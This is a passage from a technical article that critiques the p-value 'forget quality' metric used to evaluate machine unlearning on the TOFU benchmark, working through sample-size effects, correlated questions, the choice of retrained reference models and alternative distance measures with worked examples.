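D is the widest gap between the two curves, whichever is on top. A model that remembers the forget set has low truth ratios, because it favours the correct answers. A model damaged by too much unlearning may favour the wrong answers and have truth ratios well above the retrained model's. Suppose 20 percent of the retrained model's truth ratios are at or below 0.7, and 70 percent are at or below 1.0. If the model that remembers has 80 percent at or below 0.7, the gap there is 60 points. If the damaged model has only 10 percent at or below 1.0, the gap there is also 60 points, in the opposite direction. If these are the widest gaps, both models get the same D and the same p-value.

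In Zhai and colleagues' experiments with 20 authors to forget, two very different models got almost the same score. The original model, before any unlearning, scored 0.00, and a model after gradient ascent scored below 0.01. The original model reproduced the answers it was meant to forget almost word for word, with an overlap of 0.97. The model after gradient ascent had an overlap of zero and a model utility of zero.

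Dontsov and colleagues report the logarithm of the p-value for a set of text-only experiments, also with 20 authors to forget. The table shows some of their results for Llama 2 7B. The retain and forget metrics each combine word overlap, answer probability and truth ratio on their own set. A high retain metric and a low forget metric are good, though the natural target for the forget metric is the retrained model's 0.24.

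| Model | Retain metric | Forget metric | Log p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.0 |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.26 | 0.42 | −3.92 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.26 | 0.24 | −4.92 |
| LLMU | 0.03 | 0.01 | −2.31 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | −17.22 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.62 | −44.46 |
| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 0.01 | −48.59 |

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but the models rank the same in any base. Gradient ascent destroyed the model's performance on the retain set and scored far below the original. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with "I don't know" answers and a term to protect other knowledge, did almost as much damage but scored above the original. The "I don't know" model matched the retrained one on both metrics to two decimal places, yet it scored lower than the model that had unlearned nothing. NPO kept its performance on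 the retain set, but its forget metric got worse, and it had one of the lowest scores.

A wrecked model is further from the retrained model than the original is, so it should get a lower score if the score measures distance. But Maini and colleagues read a low p-value as a sign of "privacy leakage", and the gradient ascent model, with a forget metric of zero, shows little sign of retaining information about the authors. This case also violates the requirement set by Miao and colleagues that a model with no unlearning should get the worst score. That requirement makes sense for a measure of how much a model has forgotten, but a measure of closeness to the retrained model will violate it whenever an unlearning method does enough damage.

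How far a wrecked model can score below the original depends partly on how much the original had memorized. The original in the table scored about 0.0001 if the logarithm is base 10, or 0.02 if it is natural. In Maini and colleagues' tests, a Llama model that had forgotten nothing scored around 10⁻¹⁹, which leaves less room for a lower score. Dontsov and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which may be why their original was so much closer to the retrained model.

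A damaged model can still score high enough to pass. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, all five gradient difference models trained to forget 20 authors had a model utility of 0.000. One scored 0.322 and passed, while the other four failed, although only the random seed differed between them. Reporting which curve lies above the other, and where, would at least distinguish a model that still favours the correct answers from one that has been pushed past the retrained model.

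## How sample size and related questions change the result

TOFU's three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. A gap of 0.15 between the unlearned and retrained models passes easily on the smallest set and fails by a wide margin on the largest, because the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap.

### The same gap on three forget sets

Smirnov's approximation uses λ = D × √(nm/(n + m)). Both models answer the same questions, so the sample sizes n and m are equal, λ² is nD²/2, and the series becomes

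p ≈ 2 × (e^(−nD²) − e^(−4nD²) + …).

The first term is usually enough. But when nD² is below about 0.69, it is greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability, so small samples need the second term too. With 40 questions and a D of 0.15, nD² is 0.9. The first term is then 0.81, and subtracting the second gives 0.76.

| Authors to forget | Questions (n) | p-value for a gap of 0.15 | Gap at which p reaches 0.05 |
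|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.00025 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from setting the first term equal to 0.05, which gives D = √(3.69/n). In whole questions, a model passes with a gap of up to 12 out of 40, 27 out of 200 or 38 out of 400. Because n is in the exponent, p falls quickly as questions are added. Doubling n squares p/2, which reduces p from 0.022 to 0.00025.

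Maini and colleagues' checks on the base model and on a model that had unlearned nothing show the effect in practice. KS p-values can take only certain values for given sample sizes, so a reader can calculate the gaps between the distributions from the published scores.

| Compared with the retrained model | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | gap 0.25, p = 0.165 | gap 0.145, p = 0.030 | gap 0.147, p = 0.003 |
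| Nothing unlearned | gap 0.45, p = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | gap 0.405, p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | gap 0.38, p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The base model and the model that has unlearned nothing both have their widest gap on the smallest forget set. This is the only set the base model passes, and the model that has unlearned nothing scores about 15 orders of magnitude higher on it than on the largest set.

The forget set for 20 authors has 400 questions, but the test appears to have used only 300, so the gaps for 20 authors assume 300. The base model's published score of 0.0031 matches a gap of 44 out of 300. With 400 questions, it could have scored 0.0030 or 0.0038, but not 0.0031. If later papers kept that setting, their gaps for 20 authors are somewhat wider than a conversion based on 400 questions suggests. For example, the score of 0.58 that Zhai and colleagues report fits both 19 out of 300 and 22 out of 400.

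These numbers also show how much a method must unlearn to pass. With two authors, the gap between the model that had unlearned nothing and the retrained model was 18 questions out of 40. A model can pass with a gap of 12, so a method needs to close only a third of the original gap. With 20 authors, the original gap was 114 out of 300 and the largest passing gap is 33, so a method has to close about 70 percent of it.

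### Small samples and very large ones

When two models differ, D settles near the true gap as the number of questions, n, grows, so nD² grows without limit and p falls towards zero. When the models do not differ, D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so nD² stays about the same size and p remains evenly spread between 0 and 1 however many questions there are.

Almost any model passes when the test has few enough questions, but adding questions eventually makes any model that is not an exact match fail. With ten questions per model, the gap has to reach 0.7 to be significant on the KS test. A gap of 0.01 becomes significant at about 37,000 questions per model.

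Berkson (1938), in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test*, observed that with about 200,000 observations, the p-value of a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, will fall below any usual significance threshold. If researchers know in advance what the p-value will be, he wrote, "it is no test at all". According to Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, Ronald Fisher replied to a later paper of Berkson's by attacking one of its examples, and the wider question got little attention until the late 1950s.

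With a large enough sample, even a tiny effect can produce a low p-value. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed information systems research, where samples often run well over 10,000, and found that many papers supported their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) gives an extreme case, an experiment on whether a "gifted" person could disturb an even balance of zeros and ones. In about 104.5 million trials, the proportion of hits was 0.50018, fewer than two extra hits per 10,000, and the p-value was 0.0003.

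*To P or not to P* (2013) disputes that large samples are a problem. It points out that they reliably give small p-values only when the null hypothesis is false, and in that case the small p-value is correct. On this view, a result misleads only if the researcher leaves out the effect size and the sample size. That is a fair defence of the p-value as an output of a test, but it does little to defend forget quality, because a typical TOFU results table reports the p-value and omits the effect size, D.

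Spanos lists two proposed fixes. In 1958, Erich Lehmann suggested lowering the significance level as the sample grows. In 1982, I. J. Good suggested converting every p-value to a standard sample size of 100 by multiplying it by √(n/100) and capping the result at 0.5. For the gap of 0.15, Good's rule gives about 0.48, 0.03 and 0.0005 on the three forget sets. These values are barely closer together than the original p-values, because the p-value for a fixed gap shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, while Good's multiplier grows only with the square root of the sample size.

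### A threshold defended with 4,000 questions

*DP2Unlearning* is one of the few unlearning papers to defend the 0.05 cutoff by sample size. It argues that with a dataset of 4,000 instances, this threshold avoids "excessive sensitivity to minor distributional shifts" and still detects meaningful differences. The paper's method first trains a model under differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one record. The version tested on Llama 2 does this by randomly replacing informative phrases in the training text with similar ones. When a deletion request arrives, the developer returns to that model and fine-tunes it on the retain set alone.

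But the KS test compares truth ratios only on the forget set, which has 40, 200 or 400 of the 4,000 instances, and it leaves out the questions about the authors the model keeps. The argument would also fail if the test used all 4,000, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to minor shifts. The cutoff would then be a gap of about 0.03, and the paper's own method would fail on every forget set.

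Its scores on Llama 2 were 0.9999 with two authors to forget, 0.8655 with ten and 0.1761 with twenty. These correspond to gaps of 3/40 (0.075), 12/200 (0.06) and 27/300 (0.09). (A score of 0.1761 is again impossible with 400 questions.) From two authors to ten, the score fell even though the gap narrowed. From ten to twenty, the gap widened, but even a gap of 0.06 would have scored about 0.65 on 300 questions. So the fall from 0.87 to 0.18 comes partly from the change in sample size and mostly from a real change in the model. On 40 questions, a gap of 0.09 would have scored at least 0.99.

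*DP2Unlearning* reports that the model's answers showed similar forgetting at all three sizes, and it treats the low score for 20 authors as an underestimate. It attributes this to the KS test, which can miss small local differences between distributions. But missing differences would make the p-value too high, not too low.

The paper's baselines show the opposite error, in which a small sample makes passing easy. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent on Llama 2 scored 0.77, and two related methods scored 0.40 and 0.27. All three passed, although each model had a utility of 0.0000. With ten authors, gradient ascent had a gap of 0.28 and scored 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the same gap would have passed on 40 questions.

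### Shared questions and shared authors

The formula also assumes that the truth ratios are independent, both between the two models and within each. Neither assumption holds in TOFU, and the resulting errors go in opposite directions.

Both models answer the same questions, so their truth ratios rise and fall together, which makes chance gaps between the two curves smaller. For any given truth ratio, let r be the correlation across questions between one model being at or below it and the other being at or below it. The typical chance gap there is √(1 − r) times what the test assumes. If r is 0.75, chance gaps are half the assumed size, so the test gives a real gap too large a p-value. On 400 questions, the test gives a gap of 0.08 a p-value of 0.15. If chance gaps are half the assumed size, that gap is about as surprising as a gap of 0.16 would normally be, which has a p-value of about 0.0001.

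Within each model, the questions come in groups of 20 per author. Suppose that training happens to leave one model with a strong guess about an author's nationality. Its answers about birthplace, language and literary themes may all shift together, and the 20 questions then carry less information than 20 questions about 20 different people would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

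1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same group, measured here on the difference between the two models' results. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions they are worth.

With 20 questions per author and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 40 questions on the smallest forget set count as about 8 independent ones, the 200 as about 42 and the 400 as about 83. The test assumes that all the questions are independent, so its p-values are too small. For a gap of 0.15, the p-value is 0.00025 with 400 independent questions but about 0.31 with 83. The ρ of 0.2 is only an illustration, but even a ρ of 0.05 would roughly halve the effective number of questions.

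The two errors might cancel. An r of 0.75 makes each question count as about four independent ones, and a ρ of 0.2 divides the total by 4.8, so 400 questions would count as about 333. With an r of 0.25, they would count as only 111. Unless someone measures both correlations for the models tested, a reader cannot tell whether a published p-value is too high or too low.

### Swapping the models author by author

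A permutation test, like the shuffling of the two chatbots' answers, can deal with both problems. The difference lies in what the evaluator shuffles:

1. Calculate D from the real truth ratios of the two models.
2. Toss a coin for each author. On heads, swap the two models' values for all 20 of that author's questions. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Calculate D again from the resulting two sets of values.
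4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times. The p-value is the share of all these results, including the real one, in which D is at least as large as in the real data.

If the two models are interchangeable for every author, each pattern of swaps is as likely as the real data. The test accounts for the shared questions because each question keeps its pair of values, one on each side, and for the grouping because each author's 20 questions move together, so the evaluator does not have to estimate r or ρ.

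With only two authors, as in TOFU's smallest forget set, this test can never give a p-value below 0.5. There are four patterns of swaps, and swapping both authors only exchanges the names of the models, which leaves D unchanged. At least two of the four patterns therefore match the real D. Even a model that remembered everything could not fail at the 0.05 level. A result can be significant at that level only with six or more authors. The lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, with six authors, 2/1,024, or about 0.002, with ten, and about two in a million with twenty.

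The ordinary KS test gives tiny p-values for two authors, such as the 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the table above, because it treats 40 questions as 40 independent pieces of evidence. An evaluator can learn a good deal from 40 questions about whether a model still knows about those two people, for instance by reading the answers, but the questions are weak evidence about how a method treats authors in general. The permutation test gives a valid p-value, but that p-value still depends on sample size and so makes a poor score.

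### Comparing methods on one forget set

Users of forget quality can reply that sample size doesn't matter, because they compare methods only on the same forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), for example, reports results for ten authors and twenty authors in separate blocks of its table and compares methods only within each block. With n fixed, p-values rank single runs in the same order as D does. The two broken assumptions don't change that order, because the p-value is still calculated from D and n alone.

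The reply holds for rankings of single runs, but not for the pass/fail cutoff. A p-value of 0.05 allows a gap three times as wide on the smallest forget set as on the largest, so a method that passes at all three sizes has met three different standards. The value of r can also vary between methods on the same forget set. A method whose truth ratios follow the retrained model's question by question produces smaller chance gaps than one whose truth ratios match only in their overall distribution. The same D, and so the same published score, therefore represents different amounts of evidence for these two methods.

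Readers are also likely to compare the blocks. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, NPO averages 0.793 with ten authors to forget and 0.185 with twenty, but a good part of that drop could come from the longer list of questions. A single run that scored 0.79 on 200 questions would have a gap of about 0.065. With the same gap, it would score about 0.55 on 300 questions and 0.37 on 400. This conversion is rough because the paper's scores are averages over five runs. To test whether forgetting twenty authors is harder than forgetting ten, an evaluator could draw the same number of authors and questions from each forget set, though this would discard some of the data.

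## Is one retrained model the right standard of comparison?

Forget quality compares an unlearned model with one retrained model. But models can be free of the deleted data's influence and still differ from one another, so an unlearned model could fail to match the retrained model even if none of that influence remains.

One especially strict measure in *SUPREME* (2026), a software framework for testing unlearning on image models, is the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. The best possible score is zero, but a second model retrained on the same data from a different random seed would almost certainly score above zero.

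### Why honest retrainings differ

Training involves chance. The weights start at random values, the data arrive in random order, and graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order with slightly different rounding. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much this matters. They taught invented facts to small language models from five families, and built retrained models that never saw the facts to be forgotten. For one model in each family they repeated the retraining three times, then compared the log-probabilities that the results gave to the forgotten facts. For nine facts in ten, the gap between retrainings stayed below a limit that ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the family. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so these gaps are factors of about 2.3 and 19 in probability.)

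Developers also choose a training recipe, including the number of passes through the data (epochs) and the number of examples processed before each update (the batch size). Several recipes may be equally reasonable, and using any of them on the retain set alone produces a model trained without the forget set.

### Tests that reject honest retrainings

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, showed what this does to a hypothesis test. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tried to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. The original recipe was 10 epochs with a batch size of 128. They compared the standard retrained models, which used the same recipe, with four kinds of unlearned model:

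- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set.
- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.
- Random labelling trains the model on the forgotten images with random labels, then fine-tunes it on the retain set.

They also compared the standard with two kinds of honestly retrained model, one trained for only 5 epochs and the other with a batch size of 256.

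Ribero and colleagues tested samples of models, rather than samples of questions as in TOFU. They produced 5,000 models of each kind and split them into ten groups of 500, so each test was repeated ten times. This design accounts for variation between random seeds, because models retrained with the same recipe and new seeds come from the same distribution as the standard, and a valid test would rarely reject them.

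The table shows the share of repetitions in which each test rejected the null hypothesis. MMD, DrMMD, KALE and the hockey-stick test measure the difference between two distributions in different ways. Their null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, except in the ε = 0.1 column, where ε sets how much difference the test allows.

| Models tested | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick, each | KALE | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
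|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| SSD | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labelling | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, 5 epochs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, batch size 256 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Three of the four exact tests rejected every model every time, so their results don't show which models had forgotten the images. The fourth, KALE, rarely rejected but was no better. It never rejected pruning, SSD or random labelling, and it rejected the 5-epoch retrained models more often than any unlearned ones. Ribero and colleagues suspect that KALE performs poorly on ten-dimensional data, or that the quantity it estimates is numerically unstable here. If a developer used KALE as a gate, models would pass mainly because the test lacks power.

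Allowing a small difference did not help the test separate the honest models from the others. With ε = 0.1, it rejected the 5-epoch retrained models 10 times out of 10 but pruned models only once in 10. These rates are rough (4 rejections in 10, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 74 percent), but the difference between the two is too large to be due to chance.

Ribero and colleagues blame the null hypothesis rather than the tests. They suggest a better null hypothesis, which is that the unlearned models match *some* distribution that retraining on the retain set with any training procedure could produce. Nobody has a practical test of this, and the allowed training procedures would need limits. For example, training on the retain set for only one step produces a model that never saw the forget set but is useless.

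### Closer to the retrained model or to the original?

For practical use, Ribero and colleagues propose a *three-sample test*, which adds the original models to the comparison. Its null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the originals. The test estimates both squared distances with MMD, subtracts the distance to the originals from the distance to the retrained models, and divides the difference by its standard error. It rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when the result is above about 1.64, and they treat rejection as evidence that unlearning was ineffective.

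In the last column of the table, both kinds of retrained model and random labelling always passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and SSD always failed. (Ribero and colleagues used simple versions of these methods and warn against treating the results as a ranking.) The test therefore corrects the most embarrassing error of the exact tests.

A test that passes any model closer to the retrained model than to the original can pass models that are still far from the retrained one. Suppose the retrained model sits at 0 on a line and the original at 100. An unlearned model at 49 passes with almost half of the original difference remaining. A badly damaged model at −1,000 also passes, because it is 1,000 from the retrained model and 1,100 from the original.

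The null hypothesis also still favours the method, because almost any method will pass when there are few models to compare. Ribero and colleagues had 500 models per group, while an evaluator of large language models may have one or two. Even the passes for honest retraining are weaker evidence than they look. Removing ten images probably changes a model much less than halving its training does, so the 5-epoch models may have been about equally far from the standard and from the originals. If the two distances were equal, each repetition would have a 95 percent chance of passing, and all ten would pass about 60 percent of the time.

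A stricter version would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to reject the hypothesis that the unlearned models are no closer to the retrained ones than to the originals. Small samples would then make it harder for the method to pass, though the model at 49 could still do so.

### The original model also varies

An unlearning method starts from a trained model, which itself depends partly on chance. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, by Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, distinguishes the training seed, which fixes the random choices in training the original model, from the unlearning seed, which fixes those in the unlearning. Researchers often repeat only the unlearning, starting from the same trained model each time.

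Lanyon and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with 75 training seeds in each of several settings and ran each unlearning method ten times from every trained model. For I training seeds and J unlearning seeds per trained model, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) × (variance from training + variance from unlearning / J).

Increasing J, the number of unlearning runs per trained model, reduces only the variance that comes from unlearning. For UNSIR, a method that first damages the model's knowledge of a class with noise and then repairs the rest, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged about 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one trained model gives a standard error of about 6.4 points, compared with about 2.5 points for one run from each of ten trained models. No number of runs from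 one trained model could bring the error below 6.2 points.

SSD gave the most extreme result. After Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in its published code, it always produced the same output from the same trained model, so repeating it suggests no uncertainty. Across training seeds, however, the variance of forget accuracy averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. By their formula, estimating mean forget accuracy with a 95 percent interval 2 points wide would take about 1,750 training seeds on average, although the number varied enormously between forgotten classes. Random labelling needed only one seed when forgetting whole classes, but dozens when forgetting part of a broader class.

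The retrained models typically varied less than the unlearned ones, so for overall accuracy, using one retrained model may be less of a problem than using one original model. Yang and Yeung's results suggest that this may not hold for the probabilities of individual facts.

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small experiment on TOFU's smallest forget set with Llama-3.2-1B and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, both forget quality and model utility covered nearly their full possible range. Forget quality is a p-value, which varies between 0 and 1 even for a perfect method, so the spread in model utility is better evidence that the starting model matters.

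### Methods that cannot match retraining

Some methods may be unable to reach the retrained model at all. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied *local* methods, such as plain gradient ascent and NPO, which use only gradients (directions for adjusting the weights) computed on the forget set. They considered models trained in stages, as most language models are, where the order of the stages affects the final weights.

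A model with a single weight w shows the mechanism. Suppose its error on the forget set is (w − y)², and gradient ascent increases the error by replacing w with w + 0.1 × (w − y) at each step. Suppose also that two such models learned the same datasets in opposite orders and ended with weights of 1.0 and 1.1. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1, so it grows from 0.1 to 0.26 after 10 steps and to about 11.7 after 50, and the two models cannot both end up near the same retrained model.

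Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than data points. Gradient ascent exponentially increases the part of the difference between two models that affects their predictions on the forget set, and leaves the rest unchanged. After enough steps, at least one of the two models must be further from the retrained model than any tolerance chosen in advance.

Gradient ascent ruins most models if it runs for long enough, and the theorem does not settle what happens when a developer stops early. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: following instructions, learning about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They trained versions with the refusal stage in each of the four positions, kept the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned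 the refusals. With gradient ascent on Llama 8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Forgetting was slowest when refusals came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Some pairs of models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps of it.

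A single retrained model would be an unfair target if models with different histories should have different retrained counterparts. This is a reasonable objection to the theorem, but it has little force against the experiment, because all four histories become the same sequence of three stages once the refusal stage is removed. Yu and colleagues did not measure how far each model was from a retrained one, however, so their results show only that the four could not all be close to it.

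They conclude that no unlearning method can use only the forget set, work without knowing the training history, and match retraining all at once. The result doesn't cover methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or offer formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. Ribero and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a limit on gradient-based methods that ignore the training history. That description would include gradient difference and other popular TOFU methods that the result doesn't cover because they also train on retained data.

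A model may fail to match retraining even if it no longer carries the data it was meant to forget. But the impossibility result does not show that the standard is wrong, since a developer could respond by choosing a method that uses the retain set.

### The case for keeping the retrained model

The retrained model has a clear meaning that other standards lack: it shows what the model would have been like without the data. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the point that unlearning should leave a model where retraining would have left it, and not as far from the original as possible. (Its own target is the accuracy of a single retrained model, with seed 42.)

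Fixed limits can be badly wrong without this comparison. Yang and Yeung first tried absolute limits, including a maximum loss of 0.5 nats on the facts a model was supposed to keep. The original models, which had been taught those facts and had unlearned nothing, exceeded that maximum in 41 of 45 cases. The retrained models met the full set of limits in only one case.

Requiring complete ignorance of the forgotten data also fails. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for new questions on unfamiliar material. The model learns enough about the style of the answers from the remaining biographies to make the forgotten ones fairly predictable. A rule that required forgotten answers to look as unfamiliar as new ones rejected all 16 candidate models in each of three runs. Only retraining shows how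 predictable the retained data makes the forgotten answers.

The main practical objection is that developers usually have no retrained model, as Miao and colleagues note. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) avoids the need for one by comparing how a single model internally processes the forget set with how it processes known training data and known unseen data. But the paper's experiments still use a retrained model to check that the method works. Small-scale retraining remains the best way to find out whether a measure that requires less computation is reliable.

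Even a close match to the retrained model has to cover the right behaviour. Yang and Yeung found that models could closely match the retrained one on the wordings used in training but still know the forgotten facts in other wordings. On average, these models' loss on the reworded facts was 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned.

### Several retrained models as a reference range

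With several retrained models, an evaluator can test whether an unlearned model differs from them by more than they differ from one another. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, did this for image classifiers that had to forget one category of CIFAR-10. They retrained ten models from different seeds and compared every pair on six measures of internal activity. They then repeatedly resampled the ten models to get a range for each measure, and calculated how often another model fell outside it.

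On one measure of similarity, where 1 means the same internal structure, the range for the forgotten category was 0.78 to 0.84. SSD scored 0.60 and SCRUB, another unlearning method, scored 0.52, although both had zero accuracy on that category, like the retrained models. An eleventh retrained model, used as a check, fell within the range on five of the six measures, and its result on the sixth was inconclusive. Each of the seven unlearning methods fell outside the range on at least four measures.

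Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence that a model differs from a retrained one, but they do not treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting. Their relearning experiment suggests that a result outside the range is not proof of failed forgetting either. When they trained the models again on five forgotten images, SSD recovered the category in 25 to 35 epochs, while the retrained models that recovered it took 44 to 48. A method called Amnesiac fell outside the range on all six measures, yet it did not recover the category in any of three runs.

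For TOFU, an evaluator could build a simple reference range in four steps:

1. Train 20 models on the retain set, each with a different seed.
2. Add the unlearned model, making 21.
3. For each model, calculate the average KS distance between its truth ratios and those of the other 20.
4. Report the unlearned model's average beside the range of the other averages.

If the unlearned model were interchangeable with 20 retrained models, it would have the largest average 1 time in 21, or just under 5 percent of the time. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, so training 20 would take less than three and a half hours. To assess the method fairly, the evaluator should also repeat the unlearning from several original models.

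Different seeds capture only part of the variation. Ribero and colleagues' 5-epoch models would probably fall outside a range built from 10-epoch models, so the range should include every recipe the evaluator considers reasonable. The evaluator needs to choose these recipes before seeing the results, because adding a careless one widens the range and makes passing easier. Natural noise also widens the range and makes passing easier. Yang and Yeung used the variation between retrainings as their tolerance, and 38 of 820 candidate models passed, including 29 from the Qwen family, whose retrainings varied most. When they applied the tolerance of the least variable family to all five families, only 4 models passed.

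## Measuring the gap with distances

An evaluator can report how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one, with an interval around the estimate. Adding questions then narrows the interval, whereas in a hypothesis test it makes every imperfect model more likely to fail. Several measures can give the distance between two sets of truth ratios, and they are sensitive to different kinds of differences between the sets.

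### Four distances, worked by hand

Suppose two models answer the same four questions. The retrained model's truth ratios are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the unlearned model's are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2.

Half of the unlearned model's values are at or below 0.6 and none of the retrained model's are, so the KS distance, D, is 0.5. D is good at detecting a shift that affects many questions, but it misses strong effects on a few. If a model retains 5 percent of the answers perfectly and matches the retrained model on the rest, D cannot exceed 0.05.

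The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that the values in one set must move to match the other set. When the sets are the same size, the evaluator sorts both and pairs the values in order. The gaps between pairs here are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.2, in the same unit as the truth ratio. The distance depends on how far values have moved as well as how many have moved, so it is sensitive to extremes. Among 400 questions, a single truth ratio of 20 where the retrained model has 1 adds almost 0.05 to the distance. Taking logarithms of the truth ratios first reduces this sensitivity.

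The *Jensen–Shannon distance* compares the share of values in each of a set of bins. If p and q are the two models' shares in a bin and m is their average, the distance is

√(½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)),

with both sums taken over all the bins. With one bin below 0.75 and one above, the retrained model's shares are 0 and 1 and the unlearned model's are ½ and ½. The two sums are 0.415 and 0.208, and the distance is 0.56. It has no unit and runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. It detects any difference in the shares, but it ignores how far apart the bins are, and it depends on how the evaluator draws them. With a separate bin for every tenth, the same eight numbers give 0.87.

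*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how much more values from the same model resemble each other than values from different models do. Similarity here is 1 minus the gap between two values. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them: 0.875 + 0.700 − 2 × 0.7125 = 0.15. Researchers more often use a bell-shaped similarity function, whose width determines whether MMD responds mainly to fine or broad differences. MMD has no natural unit, but it can compare many measurements at once, such as a model's internal activations.

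All four distances tend to be above zero even when both samples come from the same distribution, because chance differences add up instead of cancelling. The table shows typical values for two such samples, assuming the questions are independent.

| Distance | Unit | 40 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | share of questions | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Wasserstein, for a bell curve | standard deviations | 0.29 | 0.09 |
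| Jensen–Shannon, 20 equally filled bins | none | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Squared MMD is biased because the averages within each set include each value's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Leaving out those pairs removes the bias exactly. In the example, this lowers the squared MMD from 0.15 to 0.008. The corrected estimate averages zero when the distributions match, so it is sometimes negative.

Raw distances therefore also depend on sample size, but in the opposite direction to p-values. TOFU's smallest forget set is the easiest to pass with a p-value, but a perfect method would have its largest distance on that set.

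### Giving a distance a scale

A D of 0.14 means little until the evaluator knows how far apart two retrained models are and how far away the original model was. A simple way to use both is

scaled distance = (U − B) ÷ (O − B),

where U is the unlearned model's distance from the retrained models, O is the original model's distance from them, and B is the typical distance between one retrained model and another. In Maini and colleagues' check with 20 authors, the original model's D was about 0.38. If B were 0.06 and U were 0.14, the scaled distance would be 0.08/0.32, or 0.25, so a quarter of the original gap would remain. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model is as close as another retraining would be, and a score above 1 means that it is further away than the original. Subtracting B also removes much of the small-sample bias, since B has about the same bias as U.

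For an interval, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which treats the authors in the forget set as a sample of all the authors who might have been in it:

1. Draw 20 authors at random from the 20 in the forget set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all of each drawn author's questions, with every model's truth ratios for them.
3. Recalculate the scaled distance.
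4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

Resampling whole authors accounts for the correlation between questions about the same author. With only two authors the method fails, because only three resamples are possible: the first author twice, the second twice, or one of each. Resampling also adds random differences, so an interval for a raw distance tends to be too high and almost never reaches zero. This affects the scaled distance less, because B rises along with U. The interval covers only variation from the choice of authors, so the evaluator also needs several retrained and unlearned models to measure variation between random seeds.

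The result can depend on the choice of baseline. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) compared the internal activations of unlearned and retrained classifiers on ten datasets of tabular records. They subtracted the median similarity between the two models' activations on retained records from the mean similarity on forgotten records. The difference was significantly different from zero in all 12 combinations of four unlearning methods and three forget-set sizes. When they subtracted the mean for retained records instead, only 3 of the 12 differences were significant, and 5 changed sign.

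A minority of retained records had unusually low similarity, which pulls the mean for retained records below the median. If forgotten records have a similar minority, subtracting a median from a mean gives a negative number even after perfect unlearning. Cosma and Finke report that independently retrained models can reach zero on their measure, which is somewhat reassuring. But the gap they found is about as small as the difference between the mean and the median, so it is weak evidence that the models still retain any information about the forgotten records.

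### A distance that rewards doing nothing

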